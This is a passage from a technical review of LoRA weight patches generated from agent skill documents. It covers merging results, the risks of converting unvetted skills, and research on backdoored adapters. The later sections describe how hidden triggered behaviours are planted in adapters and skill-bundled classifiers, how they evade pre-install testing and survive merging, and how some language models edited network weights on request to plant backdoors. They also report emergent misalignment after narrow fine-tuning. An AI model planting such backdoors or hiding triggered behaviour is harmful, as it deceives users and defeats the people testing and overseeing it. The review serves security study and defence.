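over many combinations of a text s, a prompt x and a desired output y. The base model's weights θ stay fixed, and the prompt x leaves out the text, so whatever helps to predict y has to pass through the patch. After training, converting a new text takes one run of the hypernetwork.

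Text-to-LoRA, which Charakorn and others published in 2025, generates an adapter from a short description of a task. In 2026 the same group's Doc-to-LoRA generated adapters from whole documents, so a model could answer questions about a text no longer in its prompt. SHINE, another hypernetwork from 2026, uses the base model to read the text. Two recent systems for skills follow SHINE's design.

### LatentSkill

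*LatentSkill* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trained its hypernetwork in two stages. In the first, the hypernetwork converted about 171,000 skill documents from GitHub into patches. Half the time it received the whole document, and the patched model had to write it out in full. Otherwise it received only the beginning, and the patched model had to complete the document. In the second stage, the patched model learned to imitate 737 complete records of OpenAI's o3 model working on two benchmarks. ALFWorld simulates household tasks in text, such as heating a tomato and putting it on a worktop, and Search-QA consists of questions that need a search.

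With Qwen3-8B, the patches raised success on ALFWorld to 74.3% on familiar tasks and 69.4% on unfamiliar ones, compared with 52.9% and 56.0% with the same skills in the prompt. On Search-QA the gain was only three points, from 32.6% to 35.6%. The patches also cut the text the model processed at each ALFWorld step by 64%.

The o3 records alone don't explain the gain. When Yu and colleagues trained the whole model on the same records and left the skills in the prompt, ALFWorld success was 53.6% and 51.5%. The method did less well with an older base model, Llama3-8B, reaching 40.7% and 31.3%, but still beat putting the skill in the prompt.

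### Parametric Skills

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Parametric Skills*, worked on a larger scale and aimed at software agents. They trained a hypernetwork in three stages:

- On about 101,000 skill documents, the patched model had to reproduce each text. Code, procedures and instructions counted for more than the rest.
- On about 115,000 examples, it had to use a skill to answer a request or take the next step in a task.
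- On about 12,700 records from OpenCode, a coding agent, it had to use skills while reading files, running tools and checking results.

The researchers tested the second-stage hypernetworks on ALFWorld and the final ones on SkillEval, a set of 100 agent tasks that each need up to three skills. The "trained adapter" in the table is a single ordinary LoRA adapter they trained on examples of the same kind of work. On SkillEval, the model with that adapter could also read the skill texts.

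| Test | Base model | No skill | Skill in the prompt | Trained adapter | Parametric Skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Qwen3-8B | 56.57% | 75.91% | 91.24% | 93.43% |
| ALFWorld | Qwen3.5-4B | 26.64% | 24.45% | 82.12% | 90.15% |
| ALFWorld | Qwen3.5-9B | 57.30% | 63.50% | 94.53% | 95.26% |
| SkillEval | Qwen3-8B | 43.57 | 42.48 | 53.00 | 48.89 |
| SkillEval | Qwen3.5-4B | 58.56 | 57.79 | 61.42 | 57.83 |
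| SkillEval | Qwen3.5-9B | 60.23 | 60.96 | 61.98 | 63.12 |

On ALFWorld with Qwen3-8B, the generated patches scored 17.52 points higher than putting the skill in the prompt. But one of the paper's training examples is a household task in ALFWorld's format, so the hypernetwork had been trained on this kind of task and the unmodified model had not. The trained adapter had this training too, and the generated patches beat it by only 2.19 points. Most of the 17.52-point gain probably comes from training on similar tasks rather than from a better way of storing the skill.

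SkillEval is closer to what people would use skills for, and the generated patches gained much less there over putting the skill in the prompt, at 6.41, 0.04 and 2.16 points for the three models. The trained adapter beat the generated patches on two of the models. Skill texts also helped little on this benchmark, since two of the models did slightly worse with them.

Zhao and colleagues also tested SHINE itself on ALFWorld, after briefly training it on 2,000 of their second-stage examples. Its patches lowered Qwen3-8B's success rate from 56.57% to 18.61%. A hypernetwork will produce a patch from any text it receives, and nothing in the file shows whether the patch captures the skill or damages the model.

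### Adding and scaling patches

A task may need several skills, and software can load several patches at once by adding them to the same weight matrix:

W′ = W + α₁Δ₁ + α₂Δ₂

Each Δ is the product BA of one adapter, and each α sets that adapter's strength.

Two small patches show how this can go wrong. Suppose patch 1 should respond to the input x₁ = (1, 0) by adding (1, 0) to the output, and patch 2 should respond to x₂ = (0.6, 0.8) by adding (0, 1). These matrices do that, with a semicolon between rows:

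Δ₁ = [1 0; 0 0]  Δ₂ = [0 0; 0.6 0.8]

The two patches sum to [1 0; 0.6 0.8]. For x₁ this gives (1, 0.6) instead of (1, 0), and for x₂ it gives (0.6, 1) instead of (0, 1). The unwanted 0.6 is the overlap between the two inputs, 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8. If x₂ had been (0, 1), the overlap would have been zero and both outputs would have been correct. Halving both strengths turns (1, 0.6) into (0.5, 0.3), which shrinks the error and the useful part equally.

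Averaging the small matrices B and A separately, as some software does, can be worse. In this example, B₁ is the column (1, 0), B₂ is the column (0, 1), A₁ is the row (1, 0) and A₂ is the row (0.6, 0.8). The averages are (0.5, 0.5) and (0.8, 0.4), and their product is [0.4 0.2; 0.4 0.2]. The merged patch now produces the same output, (0.4, 0.4), for both inputs. Larger adapters lose less than this, and Back and colleagues found that averaging this way worked fairly well.

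Real patches overlap heavily. Yu and colleagues compared generated patches by cosine similarity, which is 1 for patches that point in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. Even patches for household tasks had a similarity of 0.91 to patches for web search. Adding two equally large patches with that similarity gives an update 1.95 times as large as either, mostly because their common part doubles.

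Size matters a lot. When Yu and colleagues varied the strength of single patches on the familiar ALFWorld tasks, success rose from 43.6% with no patch to 74.3% at a strength of 0.6, then fell to 22.9% at 1.2. On the unfamiliar tasks it fell to 8.2%. (The 74.3% is also their headline result, so they seem to have reported the best of nine strengths on those tasks.)

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Knowledge and Task Subspaces for Composable Parametric Retrieval Augmented Generation*, suggest where some of the overlap comes from. An adapter trained on questions about a document learns the document's facts, but it also learns how to answer questions. Merging ten such adapters adds up ten copies of the second lesson. Su and colleagues therefore train one task adapter first and keep it fixed. They then train each document's adapter with a penalty for overlapping with it:

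‖A_T A_Kᵀ‖²

Here A_T and A_K are the A matrices of the task adapter and the document adapter, and the squared double bars mean the sum of the squared entries. For the two patches above, the same calculation gives 0.6² = 0.36. In tests with up to ten documents, adapters trained this way usually lost less accuracy as the number of documents grew, though results varied between datasets and models. The penalty does not address overlap between documents. It also requires everyone to train against the same task adapter, so independent contributors would have to agree on one.

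### Merging skills with and without their texts

A developer who has the skill texts can combine them before converting them into a patch. Zhao and colleagues compared this with two ways of combining separately converted patches, using SkillEval tasks that need two or three skills. Joining the texts first scored 50.93. Joining the patches' small matrices side by side, which is equivalent to adding the patches, scored 47.01, and averaging the patches scored 44.28.

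Yu and colleagues got a different ranking when they combined two household skills. The model completed 21 of 31 tasks with the main skill alone, 20 after direct merging, and 19 after joining the texts. Splitting both skills into parts, converting each part, and including the shared parts only once gave the best result, 25. Thirty-one tasks are too few to settle the ranking. The difference could also come from training, because the hypernetwork in Parametric Skills had been trained on much longer texts.

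Both winning methods need the original texts. If a pool distributes only finished patches, its users can apply only methods that work on the patches' weights alone, and those did worse in both studies.

### How much a patch holds and how many can work together

To measure how much adapters can store, Back and colleagues trained them on invented telephone directories and on false statements such as "Paris is in Italy". Higher-rank adapters held more, but at every rank, recall fell once the amount of material passed a limit. Adapters with a low rank, around 4, stored the most per parameter, and each parameter added beyond that stored less.

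This suggests dividing knowledge among many small adapters. One rank-32 adapter could not hold a whole directory of 64,000 tokens, but eight rank-4 adapters with the same total number of parameters held it well, provided that the software always loaded the right one. This choice of adapter is called routing. When Back and colleagues replaced perfect routing with an ordinary text search on questions about scientific papers, the separate adapters did worse than one adapter for all the papers.

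Loading several candidate adapters guards against choosing the wrong one but brings back interference. With three adapters, adding them together failed badly, but averaging them repaired most of the damage. The best method was TIES, which discards small changes and resolves conflicts between positive and negative ones before merging, and it roughly matched the single adapter. But even with only correct adapters, one for each paper that a set of questions came from, answers got steadily worse as the number of merged adapters rose from one to five.

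For long documents, adapters recover only part of what the text provides. The table shows ROUGE-L scores on NarrativeQA, a set of questions about whole stories, and the percentage correct on QuALITY, a multiple-choice test on long articles.

| What the model has | NarrativeQA, Llama-3.1-8B | NarrativeQA, Qwen3-8B | QuALITY, Llama-3.1-8B | QuALITY, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13.08 | 16.35 | 32.01 | 26.06 |
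| One adapter | 27.05 | 25.78 | 42.42 | 44.10 |
| The full text | 33.81 | 35.22 | 70.20 | 72.89 |
| The full text and three merged adapters | 38.78 | 37.23 | 69.22 | 76.26 |

Adapters are therefore more useful as an addition to the text than as a replacement for it. They can still save time when people ask many questions about the same document, because the model doesn't have to process it again for each question.

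The results for skills also depend on choosing the right patch for each task. Yu and colleagues tested their patches with the correct skill already selected. In the ALFWorld tests of Parametric Skills, a fixed list matched each type of task to its patch. Skill-to-LoRA took the right skill from the benchmark and loaded one adapter per task. In a community pool, software would have to choose among strangers' patches, probably using descriptions written by the contributors themselves.

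### Merging accepted skills into one running patch

Zhao and colleagues also tried letting patches accumulate. An agent attempts a task with a generated patch, and a verifier judges the result. If the verifier rejects it, the system rewrites the skill text, converts it again and makes another attempt. If the verifier accepts it, the system merges the patch into a running patch G that helps with all later tasks:

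G_t = 0.9 G_{t−1} + 0.1 Δ_t / ‖Δ_t‖

Dividing each patch by its size, ‖Δ_t‖, prevents large patches from dominating. For each new task, the model uses that task's patch plus 0.05 G.

On SkillEval tasks that need one skill, Qwen3-8B scored 46.89 without this process, 53.18 with rewriting, and 56.47 with both rewriting and the running patch. The rewriting loop gives the agent feedback and further attempts, which would help on their own. The running patch's gain of 3.29 points is about twice its standard error over four runs, so the benefit is plausible but not certain. Zhao and colleagues describe the experiment as small and leave interference between accumulated skills to future work.

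Under this formula, a bad skill's weight in G starts at 0.1 and falls by a tenth with each later merge, so it halves after about seven merges and reaches a hundredth of its starting value after 44. At a strength of 0.05, a single bad skill might never matter much. But if one accepted skill in ten carried the same harmful habit, that habit would in the long run make up about a tenth of G, however many skills the system merged.

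The verifier screens skills by checking whether the agent completed the task, so a skill that completes the task and also sends a copy of the result to a stranger could pass. An operator who discovered this later could subtract the patch exactly, because merging is only addition, but only if they had kept the patch and a record of when the system merged it.

### Where unvetted text enters

Text from strangers can affect a hypernetwork's training, and someone can also convert such text into a weight patch. Parametric Skills collected about 106,400 skills, some downloaded from skills.sh, SkillsMP, skilldb, npm and GitHub, and others extracted by language models from records of agents' work.

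According to the paper, the researchers put the downloaded skills into a common format and removed "invalid or uninformative ones". They checked the extracted skills more strictly, using a model to judge whether each skill was supported by the record, practical, nontrivial and useful elsewhere. Neither group's stated criteria include security. The researchers labeled 4,070 of the documents "Security", but that label describes the documents' subject. For LatentSkill's 171,000 documents, the only cleaning the paper mentions is removing duplicates.

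Skills.sh is the registry where the copied Paperclip skills stole passwords for three weeks in July. Even if only 0.3% of skills are malicious, ESET's low estimate, 10,000 downloaded skills would include about 30 harmful ones. Nobody has shown that either collection contained any, or that a few would have a noticeable effect among so many harmless documents. The effect could be small, because the first stage of training only teaches the hypernetwork to preserve a text's content. But in the later stages the patched model learns to act on skills, so a harmful instruction could enter through an example of someone following it.

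The more direct risk is that a user converts a malicious skill with a sound hypernetwork. The hypernetwork is designed to make a model follow the text, including any sentence about copying emails to an outside address. VirusTotal found plain-language instructions in most malicious skills, and conversion moves these instructions into the weights. Any scripts remain ordinary files that a scanner can still examine.

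None of the three papers on skills reports converting a malicious skill into a patch and testing what the patched model does. The nearest experiment is in LatentSkill, where Yu and colleagues added hostile text to the prompt while the agent was using a harmless skill. An attempt to take over the agent's instructions reduced ALFWorld success from 52.9% to 8.6% when the skill was in the prompt, and from 74.3% to 38.6% when it was in a patch. This suggests that a skill is harder for hostile text to override when it is in the weights. If so, a malicious patch might also be harder for users to override with instructions in the prompt.

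A proper test would convert known malicious skills into weight patches and measure how often the patched model carries out the harmful step, compared with a model that reads the same text. The result is hard to predict because conversion loses detail. An exact address might be lost, but a general habit, such as recommending one company's products, might carry over very well.

### What conversion loses

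The most obvious loss is the readable text, which users could have checked before installing the skill. Yu and colleagues consider this an advantage because it makes a company's private procedures less exposed. A skill's owner and its users therefore have conflicting interests here.

Weight patches are also harder to edit than text skills. If a tax rate changes, the maintainer of a text skill changes one number, and anyone can compare the two versions to confirm that nothing else changed. With a hypernetwork, the maintainer edits the text and quickly converts it again, but numbers throughout the patch may change, so comparing the old and new files doesn't show what was edited. With Skill-to-LoRA, the maintainer must also generate new examples and train again.

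Details can disappear in the conversion. Zhang and Qi warn that their adapters learn a skill's main effect and may drop rare cases or exact settings. When Zhao and colleagues asked patched models to write out skill documents that the hypernetwork had not trained on, a judging model gave the results 39.7 out of 100 on average. Their scoring guide describes marks in that range as related to the subject but missing the core answer. Such a patch might fill in an ordinary tax form correctly and forget the exception for people who moved abroad in the middle of the year. (A poor reconstruction doesn't prove that private text is safe from someone who sets out to recover it.)

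A hypernetwork and the patches it generates work with only one base model, so Zhao and colleagues had to train a separate hypernetwork for each of their three Qwen models. Someone who has a patch but not its source text would have to start again when the base model changes, because they would have nothing to convert into a new patch.

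## Hidden behaviour planted in weight patches

An attacker can train harmful behaviour directly into a weight patch, without converting a malicious text into one. They can also tie the behaviour to a trigger, so that the patch works as advertised until the trigger appears.

### Why ordinary tests miss a backdoor

VirusTotal's sales-email example included a sentence telling the agent to copy every message to an outside address, which a careful reviewer could have found. An adapter can encode the same behaviour in its weights, where there is no such sentence to read.

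Testing the adapter reveals the hidden behaviour only if a test request contains the trigger. Suppose the trigger occurs in one request out of 100,000. A user who tries 1,000 requests before installing the adapter has about a 1% chance of including the trigger. If 10,000 people then each make 20 requests a day, the trigger will come up about twice a day.

Liu and colleagues (2024) altered a programming adapter for Llama-2-7B so that the model would mention Amazon when answering questions about OpenAI. The model did so in 85% of those answers with the altered adapter and in none with the clean one. On a standard programming test, it scored 17.4% with no adapter, 19.8% with the clean one and 19.4% with the altered one. Someone who tested the altered adapter only on programming would have concluded that it worked.

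*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* demonstrates that poisoned training data can plant a backdoor in an adapter, so a publisher who trains on somebody else's data could release a backdoored adapter without knowing it.

### Attack success and clean-task performance

For backdoors, the attack success rate is

ASR = (triggered inputs that produce the attacker's chosen behaviour) / (all triggered inputs)

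Clean-task performance is an adapter's score on its advertised task when no trigger is present. It is most informative when compared with the same adapter's score before anyone tampered with it.

A study of backdoored patches has to report both attack success rate and clean-task performance, because a backdoor is a practical danger only if the patch is good enough to install and the hidden behaviour is then reliable. A patch that made a model insult every user would have an attack success rate of 100%, but people would quickly notice and delete it. A harmless patch could have excellent clean-task performance and an attack success rate near zero.

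Some studies also report the false-trigger rate, the share of inputs without the trigger that still set off the hidden behaviour. Task scores can miss these cases. For example, a medical adapter that sometimes recommends one company's drug without the trigger might still do well on exam questions.

### One hidden behaviour in many adapters

Liu, Zhong and colleagues (*LoRATK*, Findings of EMNLP, 2025) tested whether an attacker could train a hidden behaviour once and add it to many useful adapters.

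They argue that adapter sharing suits an unknown publisher. Few people would download a complete language model from a stranger when Meta and Qwen offer tested ones. An adapter is small and easy to try, and it may do a specialized job that no well-known publisher's adapter does, such as playing a particular fictional character. Adapter users also often run models on their own computers, where no company monitors the output. But people install adapters for better performance, so an attacker has to preserve most of it in the altered version, a point that *JailbreakLoRA* (2026) also makes.

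The researchers trained useful adapters for commonsense reasoning, medical questions and programming, in versions that changed different sets of weight matrices. They trained three hidden behaviours separately (ignoring safety training, replying with hostility and refusing to answer) and merged them with the useful adapters without further training. The table gives average results for the method they recommend, which they chose partly because it leaves adapters with an ordinary-looking structure.

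| Base model | Task | Useful adapter alone | After merging | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Commonsense reasoning | 87.5% | 84.7% | 95.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Medical questions | 65.0% | 62.5% | 98.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Programming | 43.7% | 34.0% | 99.6% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | Commonsense reasoning | 86.2% | 85.7% | 72.6% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | Medical questions | 60.0% | 57.5% | 99.4% |
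| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | Programming | 34.3% | 26.3% | 99.4% |

The two models had different kinds of trigger, so the table doesn't show which is more vulnerable. On a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the attack success rate was about 97% for both medical questions and programming.

The hidden behaviour usually survived merging. The adapters stayed useful for commonsense and medical questions but lost more than a fifth of their score in programming. A user who had the clean adapter's score could notice the drop, but someone who finds the altered adapter under a new name can compare it only with the base model. On commonsense reasoning, Llama scored 70.4% without an adapter, so the altered adapter would still look like a gain of 14 points.

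The hidden behaviour does not always survive merging. With the simplest merging method, the attack succeeded only 55% of the time on Llama's commonsense tasks. For adapters with one uncommon structure, even the recommended method gave a commonsense score of about 75%. Liu and colleagues warn against assuming that other hidden behaviours would survive as well.

The attacker also controls the merge in these tests. When a community pool combines many patches, as in the running patch from Parametric Skills, the operator sets the strengths and each patch contributes very little. LoRATK doesn't show that a backdoor would survive that much dilution.

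### Altered copies of public adapters

The useful adapters in LoRATK came from the researchers' own training runs. The NDSS security conference paper *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) used adapters that other people had already published. The attacker downloads a public adapter, adds a hidden behaviour without the original training data, and releases the result as equivalent to the original.

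They tested six adapters, and the table covers the four in their main comparison. Each task has its own measure, so scores are comparable only within a row.

| Adapter's job | Hidden behaviour | Task score before | Task score after | Attack success rate | False-trigger rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether content is safe | Labels malicious content as safe | 93.1 | 95.4 | 82.4% | 6.8% |
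| General chat | Describes one politician negatively | 83.0 | 81.6 | 78.2% | 34.5% |
| Masking personal details | Leaves the details visible | 95.7 | 96.3 | 76.6% | 18.2% |
| Medical questions | Recommends a particular brand | 64.9 | 64.3 | 67.1% | 33.8% |

Two of the altered adapters scored slightly higher than the originals, so a user comparing task scores might have chosen the compromised version. The attack success rates are lower than most in LoRATK, but a behaviour that appears two times out of three is enough to promote a drug.

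The attack's weak point is its rate of false triggers. Chen and colleagues emphasize that they cut false triggers by 50% to 70% compared with other attacks, but two of the four adapters still showed the hidden behaviour on about a third of the test inputs without the trigger. Inputs less similar to the trigger set off the behaviour less often, so everyday requests might produce fewer false triggers than these figures suggest. Still, a tester has more chances to find a backdoor that also responds to inputs resembling its trigger.

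The comparison with other attacks shows that the attack success rate and the false-trigger rate can each be misleading on their own. Simply adding a hidden behaviour's weights to those of the adapter that masks personal details produced false triggers only 2.5% of the time, but the attack worked only 31% of the time. Training the chat adapter on a heavily poisoned dataset gave an attack success rate of 85% and a false-trigger rate of 74%, so that adapter would have behaved badly most of the time even without the trigger.

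Across the four adapters, merging by simple addition gave attack success rates of 21% to 64%, well below LoRATK's results for its recommended merging method. The two studies don't contradict each other, because they used different base models, adapters and hidden behaviours. They suggest that whether a hidden behaviour survives merging depends heavily on the set-up.

Keeping training data private offers little protection against this kind of copying, because an attacker can work from the published adapter. Chen and colleagues surveyed public adapters and report that about 89% either had no released training set or used public data. The figure combines two different situations, since an attacker could also obtain the public data, but the published adapter is available in both. If two adapters do the same job equally well, task scores won't show which is the original, though a reliable record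 of who published each one might.

### Trained models inside skill packages

The same problem arises when a skill package includes a trained model. In *BADSKILL* (April 2026), Tie, Shi and colleagues studied skills that contain a small classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. Software first turns the user's request into a set of fields, such as the file to convert and the desired format. The classifier uses these fields to produce a score between 0 and 1. The skill does its normal job if the score is below a set threshold and runs a hidden branch of its program if the score is above it.

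The trigger is a combination of field values that each look ordinary. A reviewer could find the rule that checks for this combination in a malicious script without a model, but here the rule is spread through the classifier's weights.

The researchers built the classifier from each of eight open language models, which came from five families and had 494 million to 7.1 billion parameters. They tested eight skills with backdoors, for jobs such as summarizing text and converting units, and five control skills without triggers. The evaluation used 396 requests with triggers and 571 without, some of which were near misses that matched most of the trigger.

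Each model's average attack success rate was between 97.5% and 99.5%. Clean versions of the skills never ran the hidden branch. In the detailed results for five of the skills, the backdoored versions correctly handled at least 95.8% of requests without triggers, and made no mistakes in more than half of the combinations of model and skill. Larger models were not clearly safer or more vulnerable.

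The researchers also altered the wording of requests to see whether small changes would disable the trigger. They did this with the smallest model.

| Change to the request | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 98.9% |
| 10% word swaps | 95.4% |
| 5% character insertions | 94.2% |
| 5% character deletions | 92.3% |
| 5% typing errors | 88.6% |
| 10% typing errors | 80.7% |

Slightly scrambling every request would therefore be a poor defence. It could also activate the hidden branch by accident. With 10% typing errors, the unit-conversion skill sent 11.5% of the requests without triggers to that branch.

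These results come from a simulation modelled on OpenClaw, in which the requests were in English and the hidden action was harmless and only wrote a marker file. Tie and colleagues tested no defences. In their design, the hidden action also needs ordinary program code, which a reviewer could find even without knowing when it runs. There would be no such code to find if a bundled model did harm through its own answers, for example by labelling malicious files as safe.

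Anyone installing a skill of this kind therefore has to decide whether to trust a model as well as software. A scanner can check the instructions and scripts, and a hash can show that the model file hasn't changed since a review, but neither shows how the model responds to an unknown combination of inputs. Tie and colleagues recommend that agent platforms use a different review process for skills that contain models, which includes checking where the model came from, testing its behaviour and monitoring it in use. A registry could start by requiring publishers to declare every bundled model, who trained it and on what data.

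### Language models that edit weights

All the attacks above involve training. In *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?* (November 2026), Wang, Lu and Li tested whether a language model could plant a backdoor by changing a network's weights directly. They gave the model the target network's weights and a plain-language description of the behaviour they wanted. The model could not see examples of the target's task, run the target or compute gradients, which training uses to decide how to change each weight.

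The five editing models were OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, along with Tencent Hy4, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Kimi-V3. The targets were a small network that recognizes handwritten digits, the image classifier ResNet-18, and Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, which sorted news articles into four topics. For each target, the attacker wanted inputs containing the trigger to receive one chosen label. The researchers left out inputs for which that label was correct, because a correct answer would have looked like a successful attack.

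All five models achieved a 100% attack success rate on the digit network without measurably reducing its accuracy, and Astra did so by changing only six numbers. The models' results differed on the other two targets.

| Editing model | ResNet-18: attack success | ResNet-18: clean accuracy | Qwen: attack success | Qwen: clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 1.3% | 92.0% | 0.9% | 94.8% |
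| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 90.5% | 100% | 94.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 83.5% | 0.9% | 94.5% |
| Kimi-V3 | 100% | 85.8% | 0.9% | 80.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 69.5% | 3.5% | 75.5% |
| Tencent Hy4 | 1.3% | 91.6% | 1.0% | 94.8% |

Only Astra succeeded on all three targets. It changed 119,300 of Qwen's weights (0.02%), and accuracy fell by 0.3 percentage points. The table also shows why attack success alone is a poor measure. DeepSeek's edit of ResNet-18 reached 100% attack success, but clean accuracy fell by more than 22 percentage points, and the edited network gave the attacker's label to 24% of ordinary images from other classes.

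The results show that such edits are possible, but Wang and colleagues lack complete records of the attempts, so they can't give success rates per request or say how often the editing models refused. The target models were also small. Qwen2.5-0.5B has about a sixteenth as many parameters as the 8-billion-parameter models in LoRATK. Choosing among four topics is also much simpler than writing text or using tools. The editing models changed complete models, so it is unclear whether they could do the same with a LoRA adapter for a large model.

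An attacker would need less technical skill to plant a backdoor with this method than by training, which requires suitable examples, a graphics processor and some knowledge of fine-tuning. In this study, the editing model worked out the changes from a plain-language request. The attacker would still need access to the weights, which anyone can download for an open model, and a way to persuade people to use the result.

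Attacks through adapters, though, already required little equipment or expertise. Chen and colleagues ran their experiments on one consumer graphics card, and LoRATK merges adapters with a function from a standard Hugging Face library. The larger change may come in attacks that used to require specialists. Wang and colleagues mention Lazarus, a Microsoft Research method from the same month that plants backdoors in agents by reprogramming a few inactive neurons. Its inventors found the central idea with help from a coding agent.

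### Incidents outside the laboratory

Every backdoor described so far is a laboratory demonstration. Attackers have published malicious files on model hubs, but the confirmed cases involve ordinary malware or readable text, not behaviour learned in the weights.

The best-known case, from May 2026, involved a copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a model that removes personal details from text. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026) reports that the copy's loading script installed a password-stealing program on Windows computers. According to The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026), the copy topped Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads in 18 hours, though the attackers probably inflated that number.

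A case from the same month is closer to a malicious adapter. *Malicious ML Model Report* (Ali, 2026) describes a public repository with files named as LoRA weights. Loading them ran commands that read sensitive files and contacted outside servers. Hugging Face had flagged the repository as unsafe, but people could still download it when Ali reported it. The attack exploited a file format that can run code, so a user could have avoided it by loading only formats that store plain numbers.

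In November, *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reported a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. It found five malicious models with 2,428 downloads in total, though the download count does not measure how many people were harmed. In the main campaign, the attacker appended malware to the end of model files and later changed the chat template, the text pattern that software applies to every prompt. The new template made the model print a command that would unpack the malware. The instruction was in a human-readable part of the file, although to a user its effect could look like a backdoor in the weights.

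As of late November 2026, nobody appears to have publicly confirmed a learned backdoor in an adapter in general use. This is weak evidence that none exists, because scans for malware or suspicious templates can't detect learned behaviour, and a victim who receives a biased answer has little reason to suspect the adapter. Running detectors such as those in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) and CrowdStrike's *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* (2026) across a whole hub would provide better evidence.

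Attackers may also have had little need for backdoors so far. A loading script can steal passwords from everyone who runs it, while a backdoor works only when triggered and, in a model without tools, can only change what the model writes. Someone who installs an adapter today is probably more likely to encounter ordinary malware in the repository than a backdoor. Backdoors would become more attractive if hubs reliably blocked such malware, or if more people loaded strangers' adapters into agents that can send messages and spend money.

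## Lost safeguards and other side effects of weight patches

A weight patch can cause harm that nobody intended and that doesn't depend on a trigger. Training changes weights that the base model uses for many purposes, so a patch for one task can alter unrelated behaviour.

### Refusals after harmless training

Companies train chat models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with a violent crime. In 2023, Qi and others reported that fine-tuning can weaken these refusals even when the training data contains nothing harmful. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) cites later work showing that the choice of harmless examples also affects how much the refusals weaken.

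*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) defines harmless training data strictly, as data with no harmful content and no examples of refusing. The training loss then depends only on how probable the model makes the answers in the data, so training doesn't penalize a weight change that makes those answers more probable but also weakens refusals of harmful requests.

Safety training may also be easy to disturb. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found this training mainly affects the first few tokens of a response. A patch that makes a model more likely to start with an answer instead of a refusal could therefore undo much of the training's effect.

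In *Colluding LoRA*, Ding (2026) tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. An ordinary coding adapter raised the share of requests that got a harmful answer from 5.6% to 16.0%. Two other adapters, whose training included examples of refusing, lowered it to 0.9% and 1.6%. That fits the explanation above, but Ding made these two adapters for an attack described below, so they are not typical.

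Training on mathematics can have the same effect. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that adapters trained on the school problems in GSM8K substantially weakened safety in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, though less than training on harmful data did. The paper's proposed repair preserved refusals much better, but it can make a patch less useful. In a separate test with harmful training data, accuracy on GSM8K was 63.5% with the repair and 72.5% with an ordinary adapter. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports the same kind of safety loss in models that process sound.

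### A narrow bad habit that spreads

In emergent misalignment, training a model on one narrow kind of bad behavior makes it behave badly on unrelated subjects. Betley and others discovered this by fine-tuning models on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with insecure code and no mention of the flaw. They then asked the models eight open-ended questions unrelated to code. A language model scored the answers, and coherent answers that scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment counted as misaligned. Models trained on secure code did not show the effect.

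*Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) gives the original rates as roughly 20% of responses for GPT-4o and 4.7% for the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. The rate for the newer GPT-4.1 was about 50%.

Fine-tuning on bad examples can cause broad misalignment even when the examples don't involve code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on incorrect advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Every set of incorrect advice caused broad misalignment, while the correct versions did not. When a user asked for ways to make money quickly, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice, and it is harder to catch by reading the training data.

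A dataset can cause misalignment even when only some of its examples are bad. According to Drake and Eberstadt, the same team found that misalignment appeared when about 75% of code examples were incorrect, but when only about 25% of health advice examples were. However, language models generated most of these datasets. With human-written data, Wang and colleagues found broad misalignment only when the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned.

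Later studies have reproduced the effect in several open models. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports rates between 16.67% and 35.00% across four models and three subjects.

In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) trained adapters on harmful responses in medicine, finance and sport to see where the misbehaviour spreads. The responses covered four tasks: giving advice, tutoring, criticizing and summarizing. Misalignment spread more strongly to requests for the same task than to requests on the same subject. A patch trained on bad medical tutoring might therefore do more harm when the model tutors someone in finance than when it summarizes a medical article. Someone who tested the patch only on medical questions could miss much of the problem.

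### The effect of very small adapters

Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on insecure code with adapters of different ranks and found that smaller patches were less safe, even though they have less room to change the model.

| Training method | Misaligned, of all answers | Misaligned, of coherent answers in prose |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter, rank 1 | 10.4% | 15.8% |
| Adapter, rank 8 | 7.4% | 10.9% |
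| Adapter, rank 32 | 5.1% | 6.6% |
| Adapter, rank 64 | 1.3% | 3.1% |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.3% | 1.6% or less |

One proposed explanation is that the base model already contains a general pattern of malicious behaviour, which helps with writing insecure code. A small adapter lacks the capacity to learn insecure coding as a separate skill, so training strengthens the existing pattern instead. A larger update can learn the skill separately. Measurements of the model's internal state support this, since small adapters moved it towards the malicious pattern and full fine-tuning moved it away.

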